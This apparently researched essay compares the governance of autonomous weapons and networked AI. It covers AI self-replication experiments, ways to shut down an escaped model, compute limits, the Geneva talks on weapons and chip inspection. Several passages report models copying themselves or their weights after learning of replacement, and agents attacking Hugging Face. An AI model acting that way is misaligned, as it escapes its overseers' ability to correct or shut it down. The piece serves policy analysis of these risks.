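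Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions far above the ground would hit the electronics in hospitals and waterworks along with the AI's chips. If they blacked out the whole United States, and people died at the rate of the 2021 Texas blackout, a million would be dead after 168 days. A government could therefore cause a catastrophe while trying to prevent one. Using the pulses would make sense only if the alternative were extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and if leaders were nearly certain of it.

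Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people at first, but it would stop card payments, deliveries and much of hospitals' work. It also wouldn't switch off the AI. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, each copy ran on its own machine and needed no outside connection once installed. A shutdown would remove most of the danger of network access by stopping such copies from spreading and cutting them off from bank accounts, human helpers and distant machinery. But people would want the internet back within days, and defenders would have to hunt for the copies without the network they normally use to send out repairs.

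Stopping a drone attack would not require anything like this. Even very good defences, such as nets over roads and interceptors near cities, let the rest of society keep running.

### Whether a present system could hold out

No published case shows an AI system outlasting people determined to remove it. The agents in AISI's runs on the live internet worked from machines that AISI controlled, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped when something ended their runs at OpenAI. These agents had reached other people's computers but had not moved themselves onto them.

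The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment by Air and colleagues, in which the last copy of the model was still working and able to attack further targets when the researchers ended it. But nobody was searching for that copy, and the servers it passed through had no defensive layers. The experiment shows that a model can spread, but it is very little evidence about whether the model could survive attempts to stop it.

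An earlier test, RepliBench, covered persistence as one of four skills, alongside obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out and installing them elsewhere. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. However, a model needs a success rate of only about 7% per attempt to reach even odds over ten, since its chance of failing every time is then 0.93¹⁰, or about 0.48. RepliBench also tested the skills separately, whereas an AI trying to escape would need all of them together, and a failed attempt might expose it.

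Some evidence suggests that models would try to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate themselves under operational pressure, with access to a cluster of computers. In a 2024 study, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after learning that they would be replaced. Both studies put models in situations that invited the behaviour, unlike AISI's evaluations, which found no spontaneous attempts.

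A leading model that escaped today would probably not last long without human help, because the owners of the chips it needs would soon notice it. A small downloadable model might survive for months on neglected machines, but it could do much less damage. Barnett also accepts that some systems might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm. The danger will grow if developers fit today's best abilities into models that run on ordinary hardware.

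### What release or theft changes

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. His answer depends mostly on the difference between training a model and running it. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips to train, but only a few to run. A government that wants to prevent training can watch a small number of enormous sites. Once the model exists, the government has to worry about every small cluster that could run it.

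He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could directly cause catastrophic harm or substantially help develop a model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. The table shows how the task changes at each stage.

| Stage | What governments would have to control | Can it be reversed, according to Barnett? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has trained such a model | The largest clusters and the supply of new chips | Not applicable |
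| A developer has trained one | That developer's computers, and any copies that have already left | Almost impossible |
| The weights are public or stolen | Every cluster big enough to run the model | Almost impossible |
| The model spreads by itself | The same clusters, against a model that resists shutdown | Almost impossible |

Deleting the weights wouldn't restore the first stage, because one government could not prove to another that every copy was gone. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves further copies. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer could smuggle out a copy of its own model far more easily than a thief could. If only a limited group had received the weights, the authorities might still stop them from spreading further, but could hardly be sure they had succeeded.

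Barnett wants governments to be able to ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. They would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new ones as they leave the factory, and let other countries check. People could keep using existing models, provided none was catastrophically dangerous.

Such a limit would weaken with time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and the amount falls by a factor of *k* every year, one chip could do the job in the same time after

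log(100,000) ÷ log(*k*) years.

This gives about 10.5 years for *k* = 3 and 2.8 years for *k* = 60. Nobody knows whether the trend could continue that far, but it explains why he also wants to restrict some AI research. Such a restriction would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because inspectors might have to interview researchers regularly about their work, and few armies would let inspectors into a secret laboratory.

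The argument about deletion is stronger as a point about trust between countries than about safety. If a company deleted a dangerous model and nobody had kept a copy, the danger would be gone, even if a rival government refused to believe it. The ratings in the table are also judgements, not measurements. Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and he takes this as a reason to act early. It is a good reason for undemanding steps, such as keeping a register of AI chips, but a weaker one for restricting research, which would sacrifice a great deal if the danger turned out to be decades away.

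The software that lets a drone choose its target is also easy to copy, and a government could not recall it after a leak. But anyone who obtained it would still have to build or buy a drone for every one or two people they wanted to kill.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

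In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the experts work on the content of a possible agreement without settling whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft known as the rolling text as the talks went on. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with other technology that can together find, choose and attack a target on their own.

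ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the draft's central standard was "context appropriate human judgment and control". The word "context" allows very different levels of supervision. A gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea may need very little, while a drone searching a street for people may need so much that it is no longer autonomous.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. A week later, in den Bosch summarised it at a preparatory meeting, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law of war, along with measures to reduce risks and settle who is responsible. The experts removed references to design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, partly because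 Russia and the United States insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Some of the idea of predictability remains, since in den Bosch said that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

Countries also disagree about what the remaining words mean. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the terms "control" and "human judgement" create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control. Russia's delegate wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. If every army may decide what control means, the standard will change little on the battlefield.

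Even so, support for a treaty was growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, according to Human Rights Watch, the number had risen to 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (55%). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject at the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto.

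The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the next morning. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, tracked how the wording changed through the last night. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his verdict on the result is predictable, but the order of the changes is informative. The first row comes from his *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

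| Time | What the draft would have states do |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate, with a draft protocol ready by 2028 |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

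Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The parties agreed on the last version and gave themselves two years. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding agreement was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark's complaint that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities".

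Blame for the outcome is harder to assign than campaigners suggest. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as the opponents who weakened the outcome. But diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, said Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith while American delegates looked for a compromise. The same article lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

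The countries that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as they did for cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russia's consent, but Russia could stay out, as it and the United States did with the cluster munitions treaty. Such a treaty can still make a weapon harder to buy and more embarrassing to use, which might help limit the cheap mass production that Russell fears. It would do little about drones that a major power builds for its own war.

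Existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use.

### What restrains the developers of AI

Networked AI has no equivalent of the Geneva talks, and companies have set many of the limits on it themselves. The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list the AI abilities that require them to add protections.

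Self-replication used to be one of these triggers. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's first framework treated it as a reason to apply stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. In 2024 Anthropic made self-replication a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed self-replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved self-replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Over roughly the same period, models went from rarely completing the replication test to often completing it.

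A developer can defend taking replication off the list, because an AI that copies itself to an undefended server may be no danger to anyone. But replication determines whether people can undo a mistake. If a model with bad goals can't leave its developer's servers, the problem stays within one company, which can turn the servers off. The case for keeping replication on the list is therefore fairly strong, even if replication does no harm by itself.

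Companies also decide for themselves when to pause. OpenAI ended its brief pause in July 2026 without needing any outside body to agree that it was safe to continue. The next day, its agents started the message board that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

In September 2025 California adopted a law that requires large AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. This helps outsiders hold a company to its own plan, but it doesn't stop the company from training a more dangerous model.

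### What inspectors could count and trace

If nobody can check whether a rule is being followed, it mostly restrains people who would have behaved well anyway. The two dangers differ in when such checks are possible, because AI is easiest to monitor before anyone has trained the dangerous model, while drones leave physical evidence after an attack.

| | Autonomous weapons | Networked AI |
|---|---|---|
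| Counting | Armies use small drones by the million, made from ordinary parts | Few factories make advanced AI chips, and most of the computing power is in large data centres; copies of a released model are nearly impossible to count |
| Inspecting | The software that selects targets can change overnight | Inspectors can see whether chips have power, but finding out what they compute is harder |
| Tracing | Wreckage can reveal the maker and sometimes the program | Developers' records can identify an agent, if the developer looks and tells anyone |

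An inspector who finds 10,000 drones in a warehouse learns little about whether they choose their own targets, because the same drone may have a pilot one week and work alone the next. Even after an attack, public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was an exception because investigators recovered its computer and could read the program, but builders who encrypted their programs would be harder to catch.

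AI chips are a better target for inspection. Barnett suggests that each new chip contain a tamper-resistant device that must confirm the chip's location before the chip will work. If countries didn't trust one another's monitoring, they could disconnect their chips and let foreign inspectors check that the chips had no power. He points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The comparison is encouraging, but missiles have no civilian use, whereas switching off a data centre costs its owner money every hour. Smuggled chips and military data centres would also leave gaps in the inspections.

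Tracing an AI agent after an attack is less reliable. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken in. OpenAI could later identify them from its own records, but nobody would have such records for a stolen model running on rented machines.

Governments could, if they wanted to, regulate networked AI more easily than drones before a dangerous model exists, but afterwards the AI would be much harder to control than the drones. In November 2026, governments had a two-year programme of talks about autonomous weapons, while the chip monitoring that Barnett wants was still largely at the prototype stage.

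### Whether rules on one would reduce the other

Most rules written for autonomous weapons would not cover a misaligned AI that worked through the internet. The experts in Geneva dealt with conventional weapons, and it is at least doubtful that their description covers a program that shuts down power stations. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, explicitly excluded autonomous cyber capabilities. That version would therefore not have covered the military hacking agent that Dubber and Lazar fear, which is both a weapon and a networked AI.

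Rules on AI training would do just as little to control most drones. A training limit set high enough to single out leading models would not apply to an object-recognition program that runs on a $249 computer. Monitoring data centres, as Barnett describes, would not affect the makers of drones that use such programs.

Both sets of rules apply when an army lets a general-purpose AI model choose targets. Requiring an officer to approve each attack on people would make it harder for a misaligned model to use the army's weapons and for two drone fleets to start a war by accident. It would also make hijacking those weapons over a network less useful, as long as the approval didn't travel over the same network. A president and a general could adopt such a rule without a treaty. According to Antena 3, the United States said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous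 weapons in the week of the Geneva conference, though Washington still hesitated to accept a binding treaty.
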